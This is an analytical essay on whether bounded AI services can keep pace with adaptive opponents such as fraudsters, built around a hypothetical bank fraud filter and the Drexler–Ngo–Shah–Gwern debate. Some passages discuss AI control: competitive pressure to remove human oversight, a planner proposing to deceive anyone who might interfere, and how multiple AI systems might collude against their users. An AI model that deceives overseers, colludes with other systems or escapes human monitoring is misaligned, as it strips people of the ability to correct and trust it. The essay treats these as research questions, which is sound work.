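# Adaptive Opponents and the Limits of Fixed-Scope AI Services

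## Fixed-scope services and opponents who adapt

Many AI systems are services, meaning that they perform a bounded task to a specification and pursue no aims beyond it. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners and the fraud filters that banks use to pick out payments to stop. Some services have opponents who adapt. Spammers reword their messages until they get through, malware authors repackage their code, and armed forces alter the radar signals that an enemy's equipment recognises. A service that never changes becomes less effective against such opponents. Writers on AI disagree about what follows from this. Some expect goal-directed AI agents, which plan and adapt on their own, to displace bounded services wherever there are opponents. Others answer that updating a service is itself a bounded service. Still others hold that whatever keeps a service up to date is already an agent,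 whether or not anyone calls it one.

Fraud shows the problem well because there are many opponents and they make money each time they succeed. Suppose a hypothetical bank runs a filter on its customers' payments. For each payment, the filter receives the amount, the payee, the time of day and the customer's past spending, and returns "block" or "pass" in a fraction of a second.

### The service and its specification

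*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends the software engineering term "service" to AI in general. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, human or machine, and services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The bank's filter fits this description because its client is the bank, its result is a single verdict, and its work on a payment ends when it returns that verdict. Drexler also separates learning from performance. Developers train a system, and each version they release can then be fixed software that learns nothing further. The filter that a fraudster meets in June may be the one the bank tested in March. A fixed filter is easy to test, but the fraudster also has plenty of time to study it.

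A specification describes what a service should do. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a statement of what the task should accomplish and a way of checking whether an output accomplishes it. For the filter, the statement might be that it should block payments the account holder did not authorise and stop no more than one genuine payment in a thousand. The check compares the filter's decisions with the cases that customers later report and investigators confirm.

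Engineers distinguish verification from validation. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines verification as checking that a system meets its specification, and validation as checking that both the specification and the system meet the needs of the people they are for. A filter can pass verification every week and still fail validation, and a clever opponent can cause this on purpose.

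### Drift and opposition

A fraud filter would become less accurate over time even if fraudsters never adapted to it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written from the travel site Booking.com, says that seasonal patterns, Covid-19 and changes to the site itself alter how honest customers behave. Concept drift is the loss of a trained model's accuracy as the world moves away from its training data, though some researchers use the term for the change in the world and treat the lost accuracy as its usual effect. If X is what the filter receives and y is the right answer, fraud or genuine, then the pairs at time t come from a probability distribution p<sub>t</sub>(X, y). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines drift as a difference in that distribution between a starting point and an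 end point.

That definition covers two kinds of change. If customers start shopping late at night, the inputs p(X) change, and the bank can detect this without knowing which payments are fraudulent. If payments that used to be innocent are now mostly theft, the relation p(y|X) has changed, and the bank usually needs confirmed cases to find out. The definition doesn't cover the cause of either change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and Sabourin, 2026) criticizes most existing definitions for this omission and classifies drift by its causal origin instead. The origin matters a great deal for fraud because the filter itself is one of the causes.

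An adaptive opponent watches how a system behaves and changes tactics to defeat it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) identifies three characteristics of the drift such opponents cause. First, only the malicious cases change. Second, the change depends on which model the defender has deployed, because the attacker studies that model before evading it. Third, the change is always aimed at making the model fail. The second is the most telling because ordinary changes, such as Christmas shopping, don't depend on the defender's model. If a bank replaced its fraud filter, shoppers would behave the same way, but fraudsters would change tactics because they had been exploiting gaps in the old filter.

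Opponents find the gaps in a fixed service by trial. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes the crude version: a fraudster obtains several cards, makes a run of payments with them, loses some cards to blocks, and learns from the rest what the model accepts as genuine. Amazon's researchers report the same probing. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) expect fraudulent orders to gather just below the threshold for sending them to an investigator. Ordinary drift reaches a filter's weak spots only by accident, but a fraudster who searches for them sends everything through the ones he finds. A 5% miss rate measured on last month's fraud, before release, is therefore a poor guide to next month's.

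*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that fraudsters who shape their payments to match legitimate ones leave p(X), the distribution of inputs, unchanged. A monitor on the inputs, which are the easiest data for a bank to watch, therefore shows nothing unusual while the verdicts get worse. The bank learns of the damage from complaints, and according to Tax and colleagues, outside notifications of fraud can take days or weeks to arrive.

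### Refit, redesign, respecify

How much the bank must change depends on what the fraudsters have found. Updates come in three depths.

A refit changes a service's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but not its inputs or its task. Suppose fraudsters discover that the bank's filter allows any payment under £30 to an online gift-card shop, and start emptying stolen accounts in £29 payments. The filter already receives the amount, the payee and the recent history, so the bank retrains it with the confirmed cases added, and the new version blocks runs of small gift-card payments. Refits can also be automatic. Amazon's FraudFox, for example, adjusts the weights on its component fraud scores as confirmed cases come in.

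A redesign changes the inputs or the method but keeps the definition of the task. Suppose the fraudsters now buy customers' payment histories along with their card details, and imitate the shops, amounts and hours. The thief and the owner then look identical on the filter's four inputs, so no choice of parameters can separate them. Sethi and Kantardzic call this case data nullification. They conclude that retraining on the existing inputs fails and that defenders have to examine samples by hand to find new features, which is slow. The bank might add the device that made the payment and the rhythm of the typing, while keeping the same definition of fraud.

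Respecifying a service means changing the definition of its task. Suppose a fraudster phones a customer, poses as the bank's security team and persuades her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She logs in on her own phone, types as usual and authorises the payment. The bank's fraud filter was specified to block payments that the account holder did not authorise, so it is correct to let this one through, and verification finds no error. Extra data cannot help, because her payment is labelled "genuine" under the old definition.

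UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, the British banking industry's yearly count, separates unauthorised fraud, which a third party carries out without the account holder's permission, from authorised fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the holder into paying. Losses to unauthorised fraud fell 5% in 2025, to £703.4 million. Losses to authorised fraud rose 19%, to £576.4 million, and account for the whole of that year's increase in total losses. The figures do not prove that the same criminals moved from one method to the other, and UK Finance also notes that many of the investment and romance scams recorded in 2025 probably began earlier. Still, a filter built to the original specification would have let through all of the authorised fraud.

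Respecifying requires someone to decide what the task is. A filter that stops a payment the customer wants to make overrides her instructions, and no training set can settle when a bank may do that or who should bear the loss if it does not. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) records that reimbursement of victims in Britain has been mandatory since 7 October 2024 in the cases its rules cover. The definition of the scam changed along with the policy, so the regulator warns against comparing its new figures with older ones. Under the EU deal summarised in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters counts as unauthorised, and a customer who falls for someone posing as her payment provider's staff gets a full refund if she reports it to the police and the provider. Neither set of rules specifies which payments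 a filter should block, but a bank that must repay tricked customers has a strong reason to rewrite its filter's specification.

### What refitting buys

We can return to the invented filter and assume that refits are enough. On release day it blocks 95% of attempted fraud by value, and the other 5% gets through gaps. Each week the fraudsters shift another 5% of their attempts into gaps, so the blocked share falls by five percentage points a week. The constant rate is a simplification, but the gradual decline is realistic. Tax and colleagues describe fraudsters slowly sending more of what succeeds and less of what the system catches.

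If the bank does nothing, the filter blocks no fraud after nineteen weeks. Suppose each refit closes the known gaps and restores the share of fraud blocked to 95%. With a refit every eight weeks, that share falls from 95% to 55% between refits and averages the midpoint, 75%. With a weekly refit, it never falls below 90% and averages 92.5%. If fraudsters attempt £1 million a week, the schedules compare as follows.

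| Time between refits | Lowest blocked share | Average blocked share | Average weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 55% | 75% | £250,000 |
| One week | 90% | 92.5% | £75,000 |
| One day | 94.3% | 94.6% | £54,000 |

The average is 95 − dT/2, where d is the number of points lost per week and T is the number of weeks between refits. Refitting more often has diminishing returns. Going from eight weeks to one saves the bank £175,000 a week, while going from one week to one day saves about £21,000 more. No schedule brings the weekly loss below the £50,000 that a fresh filter lets through. The effect of a given schedule also depends on how fast the fraudsters adapt. If they learn to shift 10% of their attempts a week, the bank must refit twice as often to keep the same average.

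Parity is the state in which the defender's losses stay level over time. The bank has parity on all three schedules in the table, since each cycle costs it the same as the last, but that cost differs greatly between schedules. Attacks can continue under parity. Unauthorised fraud in Britain roughly fits this pattern. Between 2020 and 2025, yearly losses in UK Finance's figures stayed between £703 million and £784 million, while the number of cases rose from 2.9 million to 3.8 million. Those totals reflect all of the banks' defences, so they are weak evidence about any single filter.

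Parity also depends on each refit restoring the full 95%. If each weekly refit reached a level two points lower than the last, the filter would start the week at 45% after twenty-five refits. A decline like that is a sign that the fraudsters have found something new parameters cannot fix, and that the filter needs a redesign. The third depth is harder to notice. A bank that counts only unauthorised payments can hold its 92.5% for years, at perfect parity by its own measure, while its customers lose more every month to phone scams it doesn't count.

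### The updating loop

The refitting happens outside the filter. Someone takes the complaints, investigators confirm which payments were fraud, engineers train and test a new version, and a manager approves its release. The updating loop is all the work done around a service to notice failures, gather new data, change the service and release it again. Tax and colleagues model an anti-fraud department that works much like this. Its investigators supply the confirmed cases and also write temporary rules to cover a new attack until the detection model learns to detect it.

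The filter stays small and fixed in scope because the loop does the adapting. When a service stays bounded only because something else keeps changing it, that something else might be a further set of bounded services, or the kind of goal-directed agent that the service seemed to make unnecessary.

Whether a service needs a goal-directed agent to keep up with adaptive opponents matters a good deal for Drexler's AI-services model, also known as comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Discussions of very advanced AI had mostly pictured a single powerful agent with its own goals. Drexler proposed that general capability can come from many services, including the service of building new services, without one unified agent. Agents would then be one kind of product among others. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of an AI newsletter, credits him with foreseeing before ChatGPT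 that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services. Drexler counts monitoring and upgrading deployed systems among the services, so on his account maintaining a fraud filter takes only more services, and adaptive opponents merely add to the running costs. But if only a goal-directed agent can maintain the filter well enough to keep up with fraudsters, then the filter depends on such an agent even though it isn't one itself.

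## The case that adaptive opponents favour goal-directed agents

The case that only an agent could keep the bank's filter up to date combines arguments that several writers made separately. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Drexler's model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, published in January 2019. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised Drexler's report, replied to Ngo and conceded part of his argument. At its strongest, the case has six steps.

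1. Opponents change the task, so a fixed service gets worse. Hardly anyone disputes this.
2. The defender must therefore keep changing the service, and the side that changes faster gains. Gwern holds this, and Drexler agrees about fast contests such as missile defence.
3. People are the slowest part of the process, so competition removes them. Gwern and Ngo hold this generally, Drexler and Shah only for quick tactical decisions.
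4. An opponent's next move may draw on anything, so the defender needs broad understanding and fast learning, which one system supplies better than many narrow ones. Ngo holds this, and Shah half agrees.
5. A system that understands its surroundings broadly, and acts without people, will pursue goals of its own. Ngo thinks this a danger for any system that coordinates the others. Drexler denies that it follows.
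6. Bounded services therefore lose to agents wherever there are opponents. Gwern comes closest to this conclusion when he writes that markets and armies will penalise a lack of agency.

### Speed and the people in the loop

Gwern contrasts tools with agents. A tool works out the best action and reports it to a person, while an agent works out the best action and takes it. He takes the distinction from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the routes and leaves the driving to the user.

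The person who reads the report takes time. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, and the machine part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, which never exceeds 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay, so speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

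The invented bank faces the same limit when it updates its filter. Suppose it refits every eight weeks, and investigators and managers take up four of them. If the automated steps were instantaneous, it could refit every four weeks, which would cut its average weekly loss from £250,000 to £150,000. If it could refit daily with nobody involved, it would lose about £54,000 a week, so waiting for people costs it about £96,000 a week. That is a strong incentive to remove them from the process. But part of the delay comes from waiting for customers' complaints, and an agent would have to wait for those too.

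People can also make a fast system worse. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which humans played with the help of engines. For some years the humans helped a lot by choosing among the engine's suggestions. But around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, that the opposing engine could exploit.

Ngo extends the point to whole organisations. Ngo argues that once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Shah agreed about decisions that need quick responses, as in war or surgery, but not about strategy. An executive whose AI adviser does most of the thinking only has to check that the result makes sense, and Shah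 didn't expect that check to slow a company much. Drexler adds that a system able to make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and that people can approve in advance a strategy that allows very fast responses. On this view, a bank's managers could set limits for overnight refits and still decide for themselves what counts as fraud.

Gwern's economic argument also applies to fewer systems than it first appears to. The bank's filter blocks payments without asking anyone, so it is already an agent by Karnofsky's test, yet it still does one bounded task to a specification. Shah made the same point about factory robots, which act on the physical world but are still services. Competition may well eliminate systems that can only advise, but that would not affect services that act within fixed bounds.

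### Imitating a tool and choosing the data

Gwern's second argument doesn't depend on speed. An agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except reporting its answer, so it does at least as well as the tool, and better when acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for exploring to be worthwhile.

Opponents make that condition hard to meet. If an agent explores by letting doubtful payments through to see which ones customers report, every theft it learns from costs money. By the time it has learned, the fraudsters may have changed tactics, making the lesson less useful. The claim is also about the best agent that anyone could build, whereas a bank chooses among systems it can afford and test. Gwern himself lists harder implementation and heavier computation among the drawbacks of agents.

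Gwern's evidence about data is stronger. A system that picks its own examples can learn from far fewer of them. Take a filter that blocks payments above some secret amount between £0 and £1,000. Someone who sees random payments and whether each was blocked needs on the order of a hundred to locate the limit to within £10, while someone who chooses the payments needs only seven, starting with £500 and then trying £250 if it was blocked or £750 if it wasn't. On toy problems of this kind, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Fraudsters who test stolen cards against a filter already have some of this advantage. A defender's system trained only on last month's routine data does not, and Gwern expects such a system to have large gaps that any competitive setting will quickly expose.

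### One learner or many services

Ngo's objections concern how a collection of services would be built. He argues that many services would need similar abilities, so merging them into one system would be more efficient. If that system could also pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, nobody would have to keep retraining it. This matters a great deal against an opponent, because the bank loses money from the time a new trick appears until the next release. Shah had no full answer. In an exchange with Drexler, he granted that people can enter an unfamiliar field and soon perform well in it, but said he did not understand this ability well. He suggested that the classic worries about AI agents were really about this ability.

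Ngo also doubts that complex tasks split cleanly. While writing his post, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. He accepted that an advanced system might have parts, but thought that parts arranged freely by training would outcompete parts whose roles and connections people can specify. Shah largely agreed, expecting structured collections to come first and integrated systems to replace them, task by task, as data and computing power grew. Drexler wrote in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems, and that language models had shown how a single general technology could provide many services.

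Shah's concession applies only to data like that used in training, where he expected the integrated system to win. He expected the structured system to cope better with different data. Fraudsters deliberately supply different data, so their presence is a reason to doubt step 4 as well as a reason to want a faster learner.

The last of these objections concerns the overseer, the system that would combine the services for each new job. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes to be able to carry out and monitor complicated plans. If it developed goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Shah answered that a service can have broad understanding, and that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. He agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous, though people could still monitor which services the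 overseer called on and restrict the information each received.

Shah illustrated the division with two services: a planner that thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and an executor that carries out the plan's next step. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, replied that a planner limited to an hour could still propose deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah admitted that he had put the point wrongly. The dangerous aims would then be in the plan instead of the planner. He thought this easier to deal with, since people can read a plan before anyone acts on it, but could not fully say why. Reading the plan takes time, so the objection about speed applies again.

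The exchange came closest to discussing adaptive opponents when another commenter suggested that a police force made of AI services would be less effective than an agent doing the same job. Shah thought this likely because services, unlike agents, are bounded by definition. He was still optimistic because he thought police work could be divided into subtasks, such as watching for broken rules, that no longer look like the work of an agent. Neither side had evidence about how well this division would work against criminals who studied it.

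### What adapting requires a system to know

Some mathematics supports the part of step 4 about understanding. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that a system that copes with many changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model, a description of which things cause which others. Ordinary statistics do not supply one. For example, a bank's records may show that theft and unfamiliar devices go together, but not whether theft leads to the new device or the new device leads to theft.

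The setting has variables that describe the environment, a single decision, and a score that depends on both. A shift is an outside change to one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as making every payment come from an unfamiliar device. Shifts can also occur in random mixtures. The system is told which shift has happened and must decide without retraining. Its regret is the gap between the best achievable average score and its own. If the regret is zero for every mixture of shifts, then in almost all such problems the system's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the score. If the regret is small, the decisions give an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

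The proof recovers the model from the points at which decisions flip. Suppose a filter earns one point for each correct verdict, 20% of payments are theft, and the filter cannot see the details of any payment. Its best verdict is "pass" as long as less than half of payments are theft. Now replace a growing share of the payments with ones that are certain to be theft. The verdict should flip when that share reaches 37.5%, because 62.5% × 20% + 37.5% = 50%. An observer who sees only where the flip occurs can calculate the original 20%. If the observer then makes every device unfamiliar and the flip stays at 37.5%, unfamiliar devices do not cause theft.

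Fraudsters don't announce when they change tactics. Richens and Everitt point out that unannounced shifts are harder to handle than announced ones, so a fraud filter needs at least the knowledge that announced shifts require. Their assumption that decisions do not affect the environment is a more serious problem for fraud detection, because fraudsters react to what the filter blocks. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* extends the approach to systems whose actions change their surroundings, including settings with several agents. The 2024 theorem also leaves out changes of objective, so it doesn't apply to phone scams that force a bank to redefine fraud.

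For services, the condition about retraining matters most. Richens and Everitt describe adaptation as a mixture of applying old knowledge and retraining, but study only the first. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who cannot learn by making random decisions and watching the results. A bank, by contrast, can retrain its fraud filter, so the theorem implies only that the causal information must be somewhere in the training data, including data gathered after the shift. The updating loop can collect that information, and each released filter need only be right about that week's fraud.

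In a sequel, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered a system that pursues many goals, each made of up to n successive sub-goals, in an environment that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. If the system succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible one, its choices reveal each probability P to within √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 sub-goals and 0.03 for goals of 501. A second theorem shows that a system with only immediate goals need not contain a model of these probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main result to systems that act partly at random, observe only part of their surroundings, and can manage a smaller set of goals.

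All these versions of the sequel assume that the probabilities never change, but an adaptive opponent changes them. One could treat the fraudsters' current tactics as a hidden part of the environment, but the rules by which they change tactics would still have to stay fixed. Richens and colleagues note that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, some learning during use will be necessary. That supports steps 1 and 2, but it doesn't show whether the learning must happen inside the service.

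### Knowledge without goals

None of these theorems shows that having a world model gives a system goals. In the 2025 result, someone supplies the goal along with the current state. The proof shows that the system's choices encode a world model, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not establish what the system uses the model for. The 2024 paper defines agents as systems that choose actions to achieve an outcome and would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences had changed. This is a weak sense of agency, and a fraud filter qualifies because the paper's decision problems include classification. Step 5 needs agency in a strong sense, in which a system plans over long periods towards broad aims and would protect its ability to pursue them. The theorems take a goal as given, so they cannot show where such aims would come from.

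Drexler offers machine translation as a counterexample to the idea that broad knowledge leads to broad aims. Translating any text well requires some knowledge of chemistry, history, sport and human motives, and developers have good reason to add more. The system still only turns one string of text into another. Its limits come from what developers train it to do, so they don't have to restrict what it knows or formally define translation. A fraud filter that understood romance scams, parcel deliveries and the habits of pensioners could likewise still return only "block" or "pass". Drexler concedes that it is an open question how many tasks are like this. Planning a campaign against a fraud ring, with months of moves and countermoves, fits the pattern less well than judging one payment.

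### Where the adapting happens

Gwern's best evidence is a set of results in which adaptive methods beat fixed ones. A medical trial that examines its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Experimenters who assign more subjects to the treatments that are hardest to measure can gain 50% or more over equal shares. Bandit algorithms, which shift towards options that have worked well while still trying the alternatives, lose less than any schedule fixed in advance.

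In the trial, though, every patient may still receive a standard dose of an unchanging drug. The trial adapts through its rule for assigning patients and deciding when to stop, which statisticians can write before the first patient arrives. A bank can do the same with its filter. It can release two fixed versions, send more payments to whichever does better on confirmed cases, and have a separate program choose which payments investigators should examine next. The bank then gains from adaptive testing and from choosing its own data, while both versions of the filter remain fixed. Gwern's example of AlphaGo, the Go program that rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, also fits this arrangement, because the self-play was training and developers can freeze the resulting program.

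Adaptive methods work better, which is a reason to have a good updating loop but not, by itself, a reason to put an agent inside the service. Gwern could reply that the loop is then the agent, since he counts choosing data and tuning a model's settings as kinds of action. Even if he is right, the filter would be as bounded as before.

An agent inside the service has a clearer advantage when the opponent moves several times before the service can be updated. A scammer on the phone may change his story each time the bank's app shows the customer a warning. A filter that improves every night learns from that call only after the money is gone. To respond in time, the bank needs a system that adapts during the call, although that system's task could still end when the customer hangs up.

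## The case that updating is one more bounded service

A system that adapted to a scammer during a phone call and stopped when the customer hung up would still be a service in Drexler's sense. In his 2019 report, AI systems may plan, act and adjust to their surroundings while they work, but lasting learning happens elsewhere. His answer to the case for agents mostly concerns this lasting learning, which uses one month's failures to develop the next month's release.

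### Learning as separate work

Drexler thinks that discussions of advanced AI confuse the capacity to learn with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. The expert could still solve hard problems if she lost the ability to form long-term memories. Learning and competence are difficult to separate in people, but an AI system can act without learning, learn from data that other systems gathered, and download everything it needs to know. Even a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, can act without learning, because the rewards shape it only during training.

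A changing opponent therefore creates a need for learning, but the system that performs the task doesn't have to do the learning. Drexler's list of development services includes monitoring, upgrading, interpreting people's requests, building and testing systems, and assessing users' feedback. Together these services cover the bank's updating loop. Each has a client and a product, and ends when the product is delivered. Drexler adds that work outside the task wastes resources, so developers who optimise for quality and cost will tend to remove it.

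On this account, stable systems build other stable systems, so a program can produce better filters without changing itself. Drexler grants that "self modification" may be a natural name for the process if new code automatically replaces the old and one regards the builder and the product as a single system. Whether that larger system counts as an agent is a separate dispute. Drexler thinks self-modification is a poor default model because central development has practical advantages. The filter doesn't have to include the tools for building filters, developers can use far more computing power and time than are available for judging a payment, and engineers can test a fixed product at length before releasing it.

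### Pooled experience

Drexler's main example of central development is the self-driving car. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with cars whose manufacturer collected experience from all of them. When he wrote, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. N copies can gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each copy bears 1/N of the cost of training. Each user also has to give less advice. Supervising a single machine through every unfamiliar situation might be an intolerable burden, but the burden on each user is small when thousands of copies learn from the same advice.

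Pooling cases helps against adaptive opponents. Suppose the bank needs thirty confirmed cases to recognise a new trick and receives two a week, so it needs fifteen weeks on its own. Fifty banks of the same size that share their cases would receive a hundred a week and have thirty in about two days. But sharing doesn't make victims complain any sooner. If complaints take two weeks to arrive, pooling cuts the total time from seventeen weeks to a little over two, and adding more banks barely reduces it further.

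One of Drexler's claims about pooling applies less well to fraud. He argues that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any one of N copies encounters a given error is at most 1/N, because the others receive the correction after the first copy makes the mistake. This works for accidental errors. But a fraudster who finds a gap in one bank's filter will expect the same gap at the other forty-nine banks using it, and has good reason to exploit all of them before the next release. The banks could reduce this risk by pooling their data and training different filters on it, though they would lose some of the savings.

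### Rivals, critics and red teams

Drexler's report also favours diversity because it allows systems to check one another. Engineers of complex systems compare rival proposals, commission independent reviews and red-team their designs (attack them to find failures before an opponent does). Drexler treats these as services that AI systems can perform for each other at any level of capability. The bank could have one service propose new filters, another invent payments meant to get past them, and a third check how many honest customers each filter would block.

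A red team tries some of the fraudsters' attacks first, so the bank can fix a gap before any customer loses money. Red-teaming is the most useful part of Drexler's model against a fast opponent because it is the only part that can work before complaints arrive. However, a red team finds only the attacks it can think of.

Drexler proposes confining the search for ways to do harm to sealed simulators, which would keep it a bounded task even though it sounds like work for an agent. His January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes very capable systems looking for military strategies that would bring destruction and power, while competing systems look for ways to thwart them. The designers can make the search as aggressive as they want, and the task still ends with a report.

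The essay reprints a section of the 2019 report on why such systems need not collude against the people using them. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Developers can instead use many systems with different training and opposed objectives, restrict the channels between them, and use fixed models that start fresh on each problem. Collusion that requires every system to cooperate then fails if a single critic exposes it.

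Drexler would also often withhold knowledge of general circumstances from each system, which is harder against an adaptive opponent. A red team that knows nothing about romance scams will not invent one, and Ngo objected that defenders need broad understanding because the next attack may draw on anything. The bank can supply that knowledge and keep the other restrictions. But the more its systems know about one another and about past rounds, the weaker the argument that they won't collude.

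### Fast responses and slow choices

Drexler expects machines to take over fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading on financial markets. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less clear criteria, so quality matters more than speed. A strategy chosen slowly can still include fast responses. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades and which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. If time is short, a leader could also scan a menu of good options and choose by instinct. Drexler expects that events will rarely demand an unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed.

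The three depths of update fit this distinction fairly well. Refits are tactical, since managers can set limits for them in advance, and respecifying is strategic. Redesigns fall in between. For example, managers should consider the privacy and cost of collecting data about customers' devices, but thieves with stolen payment histories keep emptying accounts during the delay.

Drexler's expectation that strategic surprises will be rare is doubtful when there are opponents. An opponent chooses when to cause a surprise and can study any rule that people approve in advance. If fraudsters learned that the filter freezes payments to any shop after a burst of suspicious orders, they could fake such bursts and demand money from shops in exchange for stopping. In war the stakes are much higher. Paul Scharre, who studies military uses of AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that nobody has good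 answers yet for how to control escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed.

Rodriguez also recounts how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, responded when his warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Protocol required him to tell his superiors, which would almost certainly have led to retaliation. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and did not report the warning. Soviet planners had chosen a prompt response in advance, as Drexler describes, and Petrov, who was supposed to help carry it out, averted disaster by departing from the plan.

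### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler's report also distinguishes three ways people can be involved in AI development. Participation means acting inside the development process, which may then have to wait for them. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching what the process uses and produces, so people can intervene if something looks unsafe. Guidance and monitoring can happen while the process runs, so only participation causes delay. Participation is optional, though Drexler notes that it can improve the work.

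At the bank, an investigator who confirms cases and a manager who signs off each release are both participating. A manager who sets the limit on wrongly stopped payments is giving guidance, and one who watches the released filter's results and can withdraw it is monitoring. In the earlier example, work done by people took up four weeks of an eight-week refit cycle. Drexler's distinction suggests that the bank could recover much of that time by moving people from participation to guidance and monitoring.

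But Drexler makes this argument only about basic AI research, meaning the improvement of algorithms, training methods and development tools. The products of such research feed into further research and need not affect the outside world directly, so people have time to catch a problem before it does harm. He says that applications usually affect people directly, that many will need extensive human involvement, and that they fall outside his argument. Elsewhere in the report he calls human guidance "typically essential" to the value and safety of applications. A new version of a fraud filter is an application, and it faces real opponents as soon as the bank releases it. His argument that oversight need not slow development therefore doesn't cover updates against adaptive opponents.

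The omission matters because monitoring takes time too, and a faulty filter does damage until someone notices. Suppose the bank's staff approve one refit a week and catch every faulty version. By the earlier figures, daily automatic refits would save about £21,000 a week. Now suppose that one automatic version in fifty has a fault that lets through an extra quarter of attempted fraud, and that the fault persists in later versions until monitors notice it. With £1 million of attempted fraud a week, each fault costs about £36,000 if monitors take a day to notice it and £250,000 if they take a week. A fault appears about every seven weeks, so the average weekly cost is roughly £5,000 with one-day monitoring and £35,000 with one-week monitoring. Automatic release therefore saves money if monitors notice faults within a day, but loses money if they take a week. Slow monitoring is realistic because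 monitors would learn of missed fraud largely from customers' complaints.

Drexler's claim has not yet been tested, even for basic research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data on automated AI research consist mainly of capability benchmarks. These may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether oversight can keep pace.

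### What a defender of the model could reply

Other parts of Drexler's report offer a partial reply. If people approve limits in advance, they make the important choice once, before the contest speeds up. Testing before release catches routine faults, and pooling reduces the human judgement each organisation needs, since one investigator's verdict on a new trick can improve the filters of fifty banks. AI can also reduce the work of giving guidance. Drexler proposes systems that predict what people would approve of, and that ask for advice when they predict concern but are unsure about approval. Other AI systems could criticise and monitor the work. On this view, people would take part only in the updates that need them.

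These replies are convincing for refits, where the task stays the same and the limits are easy to state. They are weaker for new kinds of attack, because a system that asks for help only when it expects concern has to recognise what is concerning, and opponents design their attacks to look harmless. In the earlier example, a run of £29 gift-card payments worked because nothing about it would have prompted the filter to ask for help.

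Redesigns are slow for a different reason, since engineers have to find new inputs and build them into the system. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, a more recent essay, Drexler expects automation to cut some complex work on AI systems from months to days and let teams test hundreds of designs at once. That would make redesigns much faster. But fraudsters could use similar tools to develop attacks, so the bank might not end up any further ahead.

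### Drexler's later revisions

In 2023, after large language models had arrived, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He judged that its general picture fitted the facts quite well, but withdrew part of his case against general agents. In 2019 he had argued that a single general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services and would offer no compelling extra value. He now wrote that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut the argument about difficulty, and that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than he had thought. He still saw less value in them than in services, but thought people would probably build them anyway. He kept his earlier position on oversight, including the warning that automating applications brings different risks.

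If general agents are easy to obtain, a bank might find it simpler to put one agent in charge of the whole updating loop than to assemble a dozen services. The case for services then depends on their being easier to test and control. Drexler makes that case in a restatement of his model called "open agency", in which plans are written out for people to read and tasks have limits on time and budget. He argues that separate roles and small steps make failures less catastrophic when the individual systems are imperfectly aligned.

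His essays since June 2024, published in the newsletter *AI Prospects*, still separate learning from use. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on twenty-seven of them, he describes a frozen model as stable because it performs without modifying itself, and says developers can keep to this pattern "wherever it is useful". That leaves open what they should do when an opponent adapts faster than they can release new versions.

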